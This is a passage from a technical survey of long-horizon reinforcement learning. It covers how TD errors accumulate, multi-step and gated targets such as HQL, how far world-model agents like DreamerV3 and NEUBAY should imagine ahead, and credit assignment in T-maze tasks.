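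In a group of long simulated tasks, this method raised the success rate from 52.0 to 71.2 per cent. Choosing starting points uniformly or favouring late ones throughout training gave lower rates. Tang and colleagues choose the starting points using a network that estimates progress. When they used its estimates as a reward instead, performance was poor, probably because the estimates were unreliable in unfamiliar states.

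### A drone that flew away from its goal

Value can spread back over many more steps than one imagined trajectory covers. *AirDreamer* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) uses DreamerV3 to train a drone to fly around obstacles using a depth camera. The drone receives 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 5 for a collision, and either event ends the episode. Smaller terms give 10 points per metre of progress towards the goal and penalise flying close to obstacles or at the wrong height.

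In one test, a real drone started inside a C-shaped obstacle, a shape not seen in training, with the goal 6 metres away. It first flew 3 metres away from the goal, which would have lost it about 30 points of progress reward, and covered 21.3 metres in all. At 1 metre per second and 20 decisions per second, the flight took about 430 steps, nearly 30 times DreamerV3's default imagination horizon of 15 steps. An agent that considered only the next 15 steps, or three quarters of a second, would have had no reason to accept the loss. Liu and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the goal reward, which they think dominates the critic's estimates and spreads backwards through imagined trajectories.

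This is good evidence that a critic can carry value over several hundred steps, but weaker evidence about sparse rewards. On a 9-metre flight the progress rewards add up to about 90 points, nearly as much as the goal reward, and the drone regains whatever it loses on a detour. Liu and colleagues did not train a version without the progress term, so it is unclear how much the goal reward achieved alone. The delays are also moderate, since at DreamerV3's usual discount factor a reward of 100 still counts for 27 after 430 steps. In a simulated benchmark the drone reached its goal in 59.3 per cent of flights, against 54.0 for the best competing method, but the spread was about 15 percentage points for each.

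### Small errors add up

So far the critic has fitted every target exactly, which no real network does. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive how small misfits combine. Take a task of $T$ steps without randomness or discounting, and let $Q_t$ be the critic's estimate for the state and action at step $t$. Training tries to shrink the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between this estimate and its one-step target:

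$$e_t = Q_t - r_t - Q_{t+1}$$

The true values $Q_t^\pi$ satisfy $Q_t^\pi = r_t + Q_{t+1}^\pi$. Subtracting this shows that $e_t = \epsilon_t - \epsilon_{t+1}$, where $\epsilon_t = Q_t - Q_t^\pi$ is the true error. If the value at the end is known, then

$$\epsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{T-1}$$

The true error at a state is therefore the sum of all the TD errors after it. This sum grows with the square root of the remaining distance if the TD errors are random and nearly independent, but in proportion to the distance if they are biased in the same direction. Over 4,096 steps, TD errors of 0.1 add up to about 6.4 in the random case and 410 in the systematic one. The training loss does not show this accumulation, because it measures only the individual TD errors.

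Discounting limits how much TD errors can accumulate. At $\gamma = 0.997$ with one-step targets, random TD errors add up to at most about 13 times the size of a single one, and systematic errors to at most 333 times. But discounting also shrinks the distant reward, so a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.05. Random TD errors of 0.004 are enough to produce an error that large in the value estimate.

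### The lock with 4,096 states

Park, Frans and colleagues measured both kinds of error in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They built locks with 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, one of two buttons moves the lock forward and the other sends it back to the first state. Every step subtracts a point until the lock opens, so a state's value under the best policy is minus the number of steps left.

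The experiment removes most other difficulties. The agents learned offline from data that covered every state and both buttons evenly, so they did not need to explore. The researchers also shuffled the labels of the states, so that a critic could not generalise from a state's neighbours and had to learn each value separately. They then compared a version of DQN that bootstraps after every step with one that bootstraps after 64. The correct values are the same for both, but the 64-step version needs one sixty-fourth as many bootstrapping steps to carry them back.

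As the locks grew, the one-step agent's success rate fell faster than the 64-step agent's. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's value estimates were much further from the true values and became less accurate with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate or slower target network updates helped little or not at all.

These errors do the most harm at the start of the lock, where they are largest and the critic has to be most precise. A wrong press in the tenth state sets the agent back ten steps, so the two buttons differ in value by 10. In the first state they differ by only 1, while both values are close to −4,096.

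### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. In one, a robot arm arranges eight cubes; in two, it solves a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons; and in the last, a humanoid walks through a giant maze. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each task, a thousand times the usual amount. To exclude other sources of difficulty, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and removed test goals that required agents to go beyond the data.

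None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. The data were probably not the cause, because the same methods generally did well on data collected in the same way with two cubes or 16 buttons. Network size was not the main obstacle either, because models with 591 million parameters, 35 times as many as before, did better on some tasks but still did not master them after eight days of training. None of the other changes tried, including transformers, more critics, larger batches and five times as much training, helped on every task.

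Replacing one-step targets with targets of 25 or 50 steps helped on many of the tasks, with the same networks and otherwise the same training. This did not help enough with the cubes, where the policy itself also needed a shorter horizon. Park and colleagues therefore built SHARSA, which splits each decision in two:

1. A network trained to imitate the data proposes 32 situations that the robot might reach 25 or 50 steps later.
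2. A critic trained on targets of the same length picks the most promising one.
3. A second imitation network chooses the actions that lead there.

Only SHARSA and a close variant achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks. Neither mastered them all, and more data did not always help. Both methods shorten the chain of updates but do not remove it. They also assume that the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches, although the variant relaxes this assumption by also choosing among low-level actions.

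All of these agents were model-free and offline, and Park and colleagues left offline methods with a world model to future work. Some of the results should still apply to agents with a world model. The sum of TD errors follows from algebra, so it holds whether a critic is trained in imagination or on recorded data. Across the longest lock, DreamerV3's average reach of about 11 steps would leave some 380 links, compared with 4,096 for the one-step agent and 64 for the 64-step agent. DreamerV3 should therefore be less affected than the one-step agent but more affected than the 64-step one.

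Two differences make a more precise prediction risky. DreamerV3 keeps acting, so it can visit an overvalued state and find that it returns less than predicted. It also uses a cross-entropy loss to train its critic to predict a distribution. Park and colleagues found that a simpler cross-entropy loss generally beat squared error because it is more sensitive to small differences between low values. But an early trial of a loss closer to DreamerV3's did not significantly improve results.

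### What longer backups cost on recorded data

Extending targets from 64 steps to 1,000 could reduce accumulated error further, but a multi-step target follows the recorded actions, which may be worse than those the current policy would choose. Learning about one policy from the actions of another is called off-policy learning. If a recording contains a detour after a good action, the detour makes a long target for that action too low, and averaging over more data does not correct it.

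Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in one approximate formula for the error at the start of a task, with targets of $n$ steps:

$$\text{error}^2 \approx \frac{T}{n}\, L \; + \; \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big)^2 T^2 \bar A^2$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared TD error and $\bar A$ is the average advantage of the recorded actions, which is negative if they are worse than the policy's own. As $n$ grows, the accumulated TD error shrinks but the bias from bad actions rises. The table shows this for a task of 1,000 steps with $L = 0.01$.

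| Average loss per recorded action | 1-step targets | 10-step targets | 64-step targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.002 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 |

With perfect data, longer targets are clearly better. But if each recorded action loses 0.01 points, 64-step targets are three times as bad as one-step targets. Most datasets mix good and bad stretches, so no single length suits a whole trajectory.

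Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) decides at every recorded action whether the target should continue through it. The agent computes targets backwards along a recorded sequence:

$$Y_t = r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1}) + \gamma\, g_{t+1} \big( Y_{t+1} - \bar Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \big)$$

The first two terms form an ordinary one-step target, where $\bar V$ and $\bar Q$ are estimates from a slow-moving copy of the critic. The bracket is the correction that the rest of the recording makes to the critic's present estimate. The gate $g_{t+1}$ is 1 to keep this correction or 0 to drop it. To set the gate, the agent samples $N$ alternative actions from a model of the recorded behaviour. The gate is 1 only if the critic's estimate for the recorded action is at least as high as for every alternative.

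Older methods make a similar choice by comparing how likely the two policies are to take the action. Those probabilities are hard to obtain from modern policies that generate actions by gradually refining noise. Xu and colleagues show that their own comparison is a limiting case of the older rule, for a policy that always takes the best action in the data.

The experiments tested HQL on the lock with 512 to 4,096 states, using both clean data and data in which some recorded actions were replaced with wrong ones. With clean data, the one-step agent's error grew a thousandfold from the shortest lock to the longest, while HQL and the agent with 64-step targets avoided this growth. With even a few wrong actions in the data, the 64-step agent failed. HQL had a lower error than both other agents at every length.

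On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts after a mix of offline and online training. The best standard alternative, 8-step targets, succeeded in 49 per cent. Removing only the gate from HQL gave the worst average. HQL is still far from reliable on the longest tasks, and it succeeded in only 28 per cent of attempts in the giant humanoid maze.

These gains can't come mainly from longer targets, because 77 per cent of HQL's targets covered just one step, 17 per cent covered two, and none covered more than six. The average was roughly 1.3 steps, so the chain of updates is hardly shorter than with one-step learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that choosing which targets to extend matters more than extending them far. The gate also relies on the critic's ranking of actions, which is least reliable far from the reward. Making the gate stricter by raising $N$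 from 4 to 16 lowered performance.

### Imagined trajectories exchange one error for another

An agent that learns in imagination needs no such gate for its imagined targets, because the actor chooses every imagined action with its current policy. A 15-step target therefore follows exactly the behaviour that the critic has to evaluate, without the bias from bad recorded actions. With a perfect world model, longer trajectories would only reduce the critic's accumulated error.

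Bad actions in recorded trajectories tend to make value targets too low. In trajectories imagined by a learned model, the states and rewards may be wrong, which can make targets too low or too high, and the actor learns to favor actions whose targets are too high. A longer imagination horizon reduces the number of bootstrapped updates needed to carry a distant reward back, but it exposes the targets to more model error.

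*Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an idea much like HQL's gate to this problem. It trains an estimator on the model states of replayed experience and uses it to decide where along each imagined trajectory the return should stop or count for less. The critic's estimate at that point replaces the rest of the return. How far the return extends therefore varies between trajectories, and later states also count for less in training the actor and the critic. The method still generates every trajectory in full, so it saves no computation.

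DreamerV3 still has some off-policy bias because its critic also learns from real sequences that older versions of the policy produced. Hafner and colleagues limit this bias by giving the loss on those sequences a lower weight and by using imagined returns, which follow the current policy, as the value estimates in that loss's targets.

### Why not simply raise the discount factor?

A higher $\gamma$ would keep discounting from erasing the diamond's reward over 24,000 steps. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a reward at that distance would keep 9 per cent of its value. The table shows what else changes with $\gamma$. Its last column assumes DreamerV3's $\lambda$ and $H$ and a critic that fits every target exactly.

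| $\gamma$ | Reward of 1 after 1,000 steps | After 24,000 steps | Value of earning 1 point at every step | Growth of random TD errors (one-step targets) | Updates to remove 99% of the critic's initial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{-32}$ | 333 | 13 times | about 140 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | $4 \times 10^{-11}$ | 1,000 | 22 times | about 430 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 10,000 | 71 times | about 4,300 |

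Values grow because the agent now counts rewards much further ahead. If small rewards are frequent, the critic must distinguish returns near 10,000 that differ by only one point. A wider spread of returns also makes DreamerV3 scale its advantages down further, which strengthens the entropy bonus relative to any one reward.

Returns also become noisier. If the reward at each step varies independently, the spread of the return grows by the same factors as the random TD errors (13, 22 and 71). The effect of a single action on a nearby reward stays the same, so it is harder to detect. Bootstrapping keeps some of this noise out of individual targets, but the critic's errors then accumulate over more steps.

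Learning slows because each update multiplies the remaining error by roughly $\gamma^{11}$, which is 0.97 at DreamerV3's setting and 0.999 at the highest setting in the table. Real training needs far more updates than the table lists because each update covers only a fraction of the states.

High discount factors can still work if each decision covers more time. Xu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.9999$ on eight robot tasks with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Their agent used HQL's gate and committed to 25 actions at a time. Its success rate was 82 per cent, compared with 53 and 46 per cent for ungated targets of 100 and 200 steps, but they ran each method only once per task. With 25 actions per decision, the discount from one decision to the next is $0.9999^{25} \approx 0.9975$, almost the same as DreamerV3's discount for a single step.

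## How far ahead an agent should imagine

With longer imagined trajectories, an agent needs fewer updates to propagate a distant reward back to earlier states, but each extra step adds a prediction that can be wrong. DreamerV3 imagines 15 steps, while other agents imagine anywhere from one to a thousand. Experiments on the best length seem to contradict one another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers lengthened and in whether the agent could still act in the real environment.

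### Two errors in one target

Suppose an agent imagines $H$ steps from state $s_t$ and uses its critic to estimate everything after that. If the episode does not end on the way, the target for $s_t$ is

$$\hat V_H(s_t) = \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{j}\, \hat r_{t+j} \;+\; \gamma^{H}\, v(\hat s_{t+H})$$

where a hat marks a prediction of the world model. Errors in the model distort the predicted rewards and the final state, and these errors tend to grow with $H$. The critic's own error at the final state counts only $\gamma^H$ times, so it shrinks as $H$ grows. A longer trajectory therefore exchanges critic error for model error. The table shows what fraction of the critic's error remains.

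| Imagined steps $H$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.997$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 512 | 0.006 | 0.21 |

At 15 steps, nearly all of the critic's error gets through. At DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, it takes 231 steps to halve it.

Raising $H$ alone would not make DreamerV3 rely much less on its critic, because the λ-return mixes in the critic's estimates from every state in the imagined trajectory. If the critic is off by the same amount everywhere, 97 per cent of that error reaches the first state's target with a 15-step trajectory, and 94 per cent would still reach it with 512 steps. The agent would also need a higher $\lambda$. A longer trajectory reduces the weight of the last state's estimate, from 47 per cent at 15 steps to 7 per cent at 50, which matters if the critic has never trained on that state.

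When every step gives a reward, each step added to a trajectory replaces a little of the critic's estimate with a predicted reward. But if rewards are sparse and the only one is 200 steps away, every reward in a 150-step trajectory is zero, and the target is just the critic's discounted estimate for a later state. Lengthening the trajectory before it reaches the reward helps only if the critic is more accurate closer to the reward, which is likely but not certain. Once the trajectory reaches the reward, the target depends very little on the critic.

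### How prediction errors compound

A world model that runs on its own output passes each mistake on to the next prediction. Take an environment without randomness, and suppose that a single prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and that one real step enlarges the difference between two states by at most a factor $L$. Under the same actions, the gap $e_t$ between the imagined and the real state satisfies $e_{t+1} \le \varepsilon + L e_t$, so after $H$ steps

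$$e_H \le \varepsilon \left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}\right)$$

If $L = 1$, the gap is at most $H\varepsilon$. If $L = 0.9$, as might happen when friction brings objects to rest, the gap never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. But if $L = 1.1$, it can reach $32\varepsilon$ after 15 steps and about 400 billion times $\varepsilon$ after 256. How far ahead a model can usefully predict therefore depends on the environment as well as on the model's accuracy.

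In an environment with randomness, the corresponding quantity is $\varepsilon_m$, the largest amount by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step. The chance that an imagined trajectory departs from the real one within $H$ steps is then at most $H\varepsilon_m$. Now suppose a task pays a single reward of 1 and ends, the reward predictor is perfect and the critic is off by at most $\delta$. The expected target is wrong by at most

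$$H \varepsilon_m + \gamma^H \delta$$

The table gives the $H$ that minimises this bound at $\gamma = 0.997$.

| Model error per step, $\varepsilon_m$ | Critic off by 0.5 | Critic off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 0 steps | 0 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 135 steps | 0 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 900 steps | about 370 steps |

These values show that small changes in the quality of the critic or the model can move the best imagination length from zero to hundreds of steps. The best length is longer when the critic is poor and shorter when the model is poor. The values aren't suitable as settings, because the bound assumes that any departure from the real trajectory ruins the target.

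Janner and colleagues introduced an agent called MBPO in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). Their worst-case analysis was also pessimistic, implying that real data is always preferable to imagined data. They justified using a model by measuring how well it generalises in practice. MBPO branches short imagined trajectories off recorded states. Its influence lasted, and most later agents with a world model have imagined only one to 20 steps ahead, as Ni, Derman and colleagues point out in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2026).

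### How fast learned models drift

*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) measures drift by itself, without an agent or a reward. The study trained four kinds of world model on the same randomly collected episodes, then gave each model ten real steps and had it predict the next 90. The four were the recurrent model from DreamerV3, a transformer, a diffusion model (which forms a prediction by gradually removing noise) and MoSim (which learns equations of motion). The table shows the mean squared error on four of the eleven tasks. Errors are comparable only within a column.

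| World model | Rotating body | Spinning body | Maze | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3's recurrent model | 0.084 | 341.6 | 2.76 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 0.023 | 64.1 | 1.75 | 546 |
| Diffusion | 0.0012 | 2.3 | 0.54 | 333 |
| MoSim | 0.0000001 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 2,684 |

DreamerV3's model had the largest error on seven of the eleven tasks. MoSim was extremely accurate on tasks where objects moved smoothly. It did worst on the two Atari games, perhaps because their states change abruptly.

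A small error after a few imagined steps did not guarantee a small error after many. MoSim's error grew exponentially with the number of steps, while the other three models' errors grew less. On the spinning task, the error fell as the number of steps increased, probably because the object eventually comes to rest. This resembles the case $L < 1$ above.

These figures are weak evidence of how far DreamerV3's predictions drift in use. Its model normally trains on the experience of its own policy, whereas Li and colleagues used random actions and supplied exact states instead of images. Squared error also gives no less weight to mistakes that would never affect a decision.

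Design choices can slow the drift considerably. Ni and colleagues had their model predict the change from one state to the next, and they added layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals to a standard size. The rescaling limits how far each step can move the predicted state, so it can stray at most in proportion to the number of steps, rather than exponentially. The predictions can still be wrong. In a simulated cheetah task, predictions from a model without the rescaling began to blow up after about ten steps, while those from a model with it stayed within a reasonable range for hundreds.

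Language models used as world models seem to have a much shorter useful range. *R-WoM* (2025), which studied them in agents that operate computers, found no further benefit from planning more than two or three steps ahead.

### A perfect simulator in place of the model

If model error were the main obstacle to imagining further ahead, a perfect model should make long imagined rollouts help. Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* by using the simulator itself as the world model. They studied value expansion, in which the agent trains on recorded steps and uses the model only to extend the target for each step. They trained SAC agents on tasks ranging from balancing a pendulum to making a simulated cheetah run, with the number of imagined steps, $H$, ranging from 0 to 30.

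The critic gained from the first few imagined steps but hardly at all beyond about five. At best, the perfect simulator raised final performance by about 20 per cent over ordinary SAC. A learned model did not improve the final score by a comparable amount, although its learning curves on individual tasks were often very similar to the simulator's. In four miniature Atari games, targets of up to ten steps did not help a DQN agent even with perfect predictions. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, had found the same pattern on the five control tasks.

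Retrace, a model-free method, extends targets along recorded trajectories and gives less weight to actions the current policy would be unlikely to choose. It did about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

Long horizons badly hurt performance when the researchers used the model to train the actor. This method differentiates through the imagined trajectory, calculating how a slight change in the policy would alter each later state and, through those states, the return. The calculation multiplies together a factor for every step, so the gradient can explode. On the cheetah task, this happened at horizons of three steps or more with the perfect simulator and 20 or more with the learned model. On most tasks, agents with long horizons never found a good policy. The first Dreamer trained its actor this way. DreamerV3's update, given earlier, avoids the problem by treating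 the return as a constant.

The critic stopped gaining after five steps because its estimates were already right on average, which left little for a perfect simulator to correct. The main evidence is that the average target was about the same at every length. Longer targets were much more variable, but removing the variability, either with a deterministic policy or by averaging 30 samples, made no difference. Changing the discount factor on the pendulum task did not help either.

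This explanation also limits what the experiments show about sparse rewards. Walking and running tasks give a reward at nearly every step, so the critic soon has something to learn from. If the only reward is far away, the critic may output zero for a long time, and a target computed from enough imagined steps to reach the reward would differ greatly from one computed from too few. Palenicek and colleagues did not test this case.

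They also left out the other use of a world model, generating extra states for training, because a perfect model obviously helps there. The Dreamer agents use their models in both ways, extending their targets along the imagined trajectory and training the actor and critic on the imagined states.

### The edge of reach

Extra training states become crucial when an agent learns offline. Suppose it always imagines five steps from a recorded state. Some states can be reached only on the fifth step. The critic's estimate for such a state is used in the targets for earlier states, but the state itself never receives a target, because every imagined trajectory that reaches it ends there. If the estimate is too high, nothing corrects it. The actor learns to head for that state, and the overestimate spreads back to states in the data.

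Sims and colleagues called this the edge-of-reach problem in 2024. Acting in the real environment would correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't do that.

Even a perfect model does not prevent overestimation, because the critic causes it. Many offline methods hide the overestimation by lowering predicted rewards wherever the model is uncertain. According to Ni and colleagues, Sims and colleagues showed that it returns when these penalties vanish, which happens when the true dynamics replace the learned model.

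Penalties can also do harm, much like the mistaken pessimism about the blue slot machine earlier. When Ni and colleagues trained agents on plays of only one of two arms, a large enough penalty kept the agent from ever trying the other. Without the penalty, the agent tried the unknown arm briefly and stayed with it if it gave more reward. Such pessimism would also steer an agent away from any distant reward that the data cover poorly.

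Ni and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and control overestimation with long trajectories. Their argument extends an earlier bound by Sims and colleagues. If $\delta_j$ is the critic's misfit to its one-step target at the $j$th imagined state, and $\epsilon$ is its error at the last state, then the error at the starting state is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j \delta_j + \gamma^H \epsilon$$

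Training can reduce the misfits in the sum, although they accumulate over many steps, as described in the previous section. Training does not change $\epsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound includes 95 per cent of $\epsilon$ for a five-step trajectory and 8 per cent for a 256-step trajectory. The bound applies to the value inside the learned model, so it does not include the model's own errors.

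### NEUBAY: imagining for hundreds of steps

The resulting agent, NEUBAY, works as follows:

1. It trains 100 world models on the dataset.
2. It picks a recorded state, together with everything that led up to it, and draws one of the 100 models at random. It keeps the same model for the whole trajectory.
3. It imagines steps with the current policy until the 100 models disagree too much about the next one, or the episode ends.
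4. It trains an actor and a critic, both with memory, on a mixture of recorded and imagined experience.

The agent sets the limit in step 3 by measuring how much the models disagree on every step in the dataset and, by default, taking the highest value. Imagined trajectories have no fixed maximum length other than the length of an episode. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of trajectory length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest trajectory was between 256 and 1,000.

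Ni and colleagues then lowered the limit, which shortened the trajectories. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level.

| Disagreement at which imagination stops | Walking and running, D4RL (12 datasets) | Walking and running, NeoRL (9) | Robot hand (3) | Ant in a maze (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in the dataset | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
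| 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |

With the strictest limit, scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets, and the critic's estimates were far higher than the returns the agent achieved. Model error is an unlikely cause, because a stricter limit keeps the agent closer to familiar states, where the model should be more accurate. The edge-of-reach explanation fits the result well, because a stricter limit also ends trajectories sooner, which puts more of the critic's untested estimates into the targets.

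The evidence is weaker for sparse rewards. The ant mazes are the clearest sparse-reward tasks in the set, and the strictest limit lowered the score on them by only a quarter. (The table leaves out two of the six mazes, on which NEUBAY scored zero.) Over all six, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best rival with a world model. Ni and colleagues attribute the low scores to a combination of narrow data, the sparse reward, and the ant's frequent contact with its surroundings, which is hard to model. Adding a penalty for uncertainty made the results worse. Long imagination therefore prevented false values from taking over in tasks with frequent rewards, but it did not make an agent good at reaching a distant goal.

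NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It did well on poor data and on mediocre data that covered a fair range of situations. In every group of tasks, its overall average was below the best rival's. Like those rivals, it used scores from the real environment to choose some settings for each dataset, which a truly offline agent could not do.

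Long trajectories and pessimism can also work together. Ni and colleagues describe ADM-v2, a method from the same year that imagines entire episodes of up to 1,000 steps and penalises uncertainty. Its longest trajectories helped most when the penalty was strong, while trajectories that were too long lowered performance when the penalty was light.

### Stopping early in DreamerV3

An agent that keeps acting may need the opposite adjustment. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier for its resemblance to HQL's gate, shortens the reach of DreamerV3's targets wherever imagination seems to enter unfamiliar territory. It adds a gate $g$ to the λ-return:

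$$R_t = r_t + \gamma c_t \Big( (1-\lambda g_{t+1})\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda g_{t+1} R_{t+1} \Big)$$

With $g = 1$, the target is the ordinary λ-return. With $g = 0$, it consists of one predicted reward and the critic's estimate for the next state.

The gate depends on two additional networks. One learns how model states move from one step to the next in recorded experience. The other learns to remove noise from recorded states, which teaches it which direction leads towards more typical states. Together they define a flow through the space of model states. At each imagined step, the agent estimates how much this flow would spread nearby states apart or draw them together, and subtracts the amount of spreading from a running total. A hard gate closes when the total falls below a threshold, and the rest of the trajectory then no longer trains the actor or the critic, whereas a soft gate closes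 gradually.

According to the paper, the flow does not generate the imagined trajectories, so the running total is not a trajectory's probability, and a low total does not prove that a prediction is wrong. Whether the total is a useful signal for stopping has to be tested by experiment. The table shows each agent's average return over ten runs at the end of training.

| Task | DreamerV3 | Hard gate | Soft gate |
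|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 946 | 944 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 667 | 744 | 723 |
| Cheetah Run | 653 | 790 | 816 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 823 | 924 | 825 |
| Pong | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

Early stopping explains only part of these gains. On Cheetah Run, an agent that trained the two extra networks but never used them to stop early also beat DreamerV3. On Walker Run, it finished about level with the hard gate. The reason is unclear. The extra networks do not feed into the actor or the critic, but they share an optimiser with the world model, which could affect training indirectly.

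A more direct comparison on Cheetah Run used a simplified gate that never closed, so the agent kept all 14 steps of each trajectory. Its return averaged 798 over the last fifth of training, whereas the full method kept about six steps and averaged 832, about 4 per cent more. This is consistent with the perfect-simulator experiments, in which critics gained little from steps beyond the fifth. None of the five tasks has a reward that arrives hundreds of steps after its cause. In such a task, the gate might do more harm by closing just before a trajectory reaches an unfamiliar state that gives a reward.

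### Direct comparisons of the horizon

Hafner and colleagues compared the first Dreamer at several horizons with PlaNet and with an actor trained without a critic. Dreamer performed well even with a short horizon. At 20 steps, it beat both alternatives on 16 of 20 control tasks and tied on the rest. A critic can therefore make up for a short imagination horizon, as long as it receives enough reward to learn from.

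Rewards are sparse in robot air hockey. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated robot arm. The agent gets two thirds of a point for scoring, loses a point for conceding, and loses a third of a point for a fault, such as leaving the puck on its own side for more than 15 seconds. There are no other rewards or penalties. The agent makes 50 decisions per second, so an imagination horizon of 50 steps covers one second of play. Orsula compared horizons of 10, 25 and 50 steps by having the trained agents play each other.

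| Match | Average score over 20 matches |
|---|---|
| 50 steps against 25 | 3.9 : 2.0 |
| 50 steps against 10 | 3.6 : 1.8 |
| 25 steps against 10 | 4.3 : 3.7 |

The longest horizon gave clearly better match results and the steadiest learning. Of the tests of $H$ with an agent that was still acting, this one is the closest to the problem of sparse rewards. But the matches seem to compare only one trained agent per horizon, and two training runs with identical settings can produce agents of different strengths.

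The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. If Orsula kept DreamerV3's usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, the first state's target extended an average of 8 steps ahead at a horizon of 10, 14 at 25 and 18 at 50, so the targets lengthened much less than the horizon did. A reward 49 steps ahead would add only 7 per cent of its size to that target, apart from any part already included in the critic's estimates. The agent with 50 steps also trained on five times as many imagined states per starting point as the agent with 10. Training the shorter-horizon agents on more starting points would show whether those additional states caused the difference. Memory also limits the horizon, since 50 steps filled the graphics card.

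The results were different for offline tasks with sparse rewards. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded data from 30 related tasks and tested them on new ones. In one family of tasks, a point robot earns a reward only within a distance of 0.2 from a hidden goal. In another, a simulated cheetah earns a reward only when it runs close to an unknown target speed. The horizon had a fairly mild effect on both. On a version of the cheetah task with frequent rewards, imagining further ahead slowed early learning but made little difference in the end. Qian and colleagues chose to imagine one step ahead for tasks with frequent rewards and four or eight for sparse ones.

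This does not contradict NEUBAY, because the agent's critic has a penalty that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the data. The penalty guards against false values at the ends of short trajectories, and NEUBAY uses long trajectories for the same purpose. The critic also learns from one-step targets at every horizon, so a longer trajectory adds training states without extending each target. The tasks are also short, with episodes of 60 to 200 steps.

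### When longer imagination is worth its cost

A short horizon is usually enough for an agent that keeps acting and often receives rewards. The agent's critic quickly becomes accurate, and real experience reveals which value estimates are too high. A short horizon is also safer if the actor's training differentiates through the model, or if small differences between states grow quickly.

An agent that learns offline without a penalty for uncertainty does better with long imagined trajectories, provided it can tell when its model is no longer reliable. With a penalty, a few steps can be enough.

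Imagining further ahead should help most when a sparse reward lies just beyond the current horizon and the critic has not yet learned to predict it. If the reward comes 40 steps after the decisive action, going from 15 imagined steps to 50 lets a single trajectory include both. The agent would also need a higher $\lambda$, or the extra steps would have little effect on the targets. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments varied $H$ and $\lambda$ together on a sparse task.

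No horizon tested so far is long enough to reach rewards thousands of steps away. In Minecraft, 512 steps last about 26 seconds and cover 2 per cent of the 24,000 steps to a diamond. Spanning that distance would take 47 trajectories of 512 steps, compared with 1,600 of 15 steps. The critic would have to link far fewer trajectories, but it would still be needed unless the model could skip steps. The model would also have to stay accurate for 512 steps at a time, even when predicting caves it has never seen.

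## Linking an outcome to a cause long past

A critic can carry the value of a distant reward back to an earlier action only if the states in between reflect that action. If an agent picked up a key 500 steps ago and nothing in its current state shows this, the critic must assign the same value whether or not the agent has the key. With a long delay, an agent may therefore need both to remember a past event and to work out which past action earned the reward.

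### Remembering an event, crediting an action

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses two small mazes to separate these abilities. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at one end of a long corridor, next to a sign that shows which way to turn at the other end. The correct turn earns 1 point, and any step that puts the agent behind schedule brings an immediate small penalty. The agent has to remember the sign for the whole walk, but it learns right away whether each step was good. Without memory, it can only guess at the junction and gets half a point on average.

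In the Active T-Maze, the sign is one step behind the starting point, so the agent has to step away from the corridor to read it. That first step is rewarded only at the final turn. The task therefore requires both memory and long-range credit assignment.

Ni and colleagues measure the difficulty of credit assignment by how long it takes for the best action to show its advantage. If $G_n(h,a)$ is the expected reward over the next $n$ steps after history $h$ and action $a$, the credit assignment length is

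$$\min \big\{\, n : G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a') \ \text{for every worse action } a' \,\big\}$$

where $a^*$ is the best action. A task's length is the value for the hardest decision that its best policy faces. It is 1 in the passive maze and the full length of the episode in the active one.

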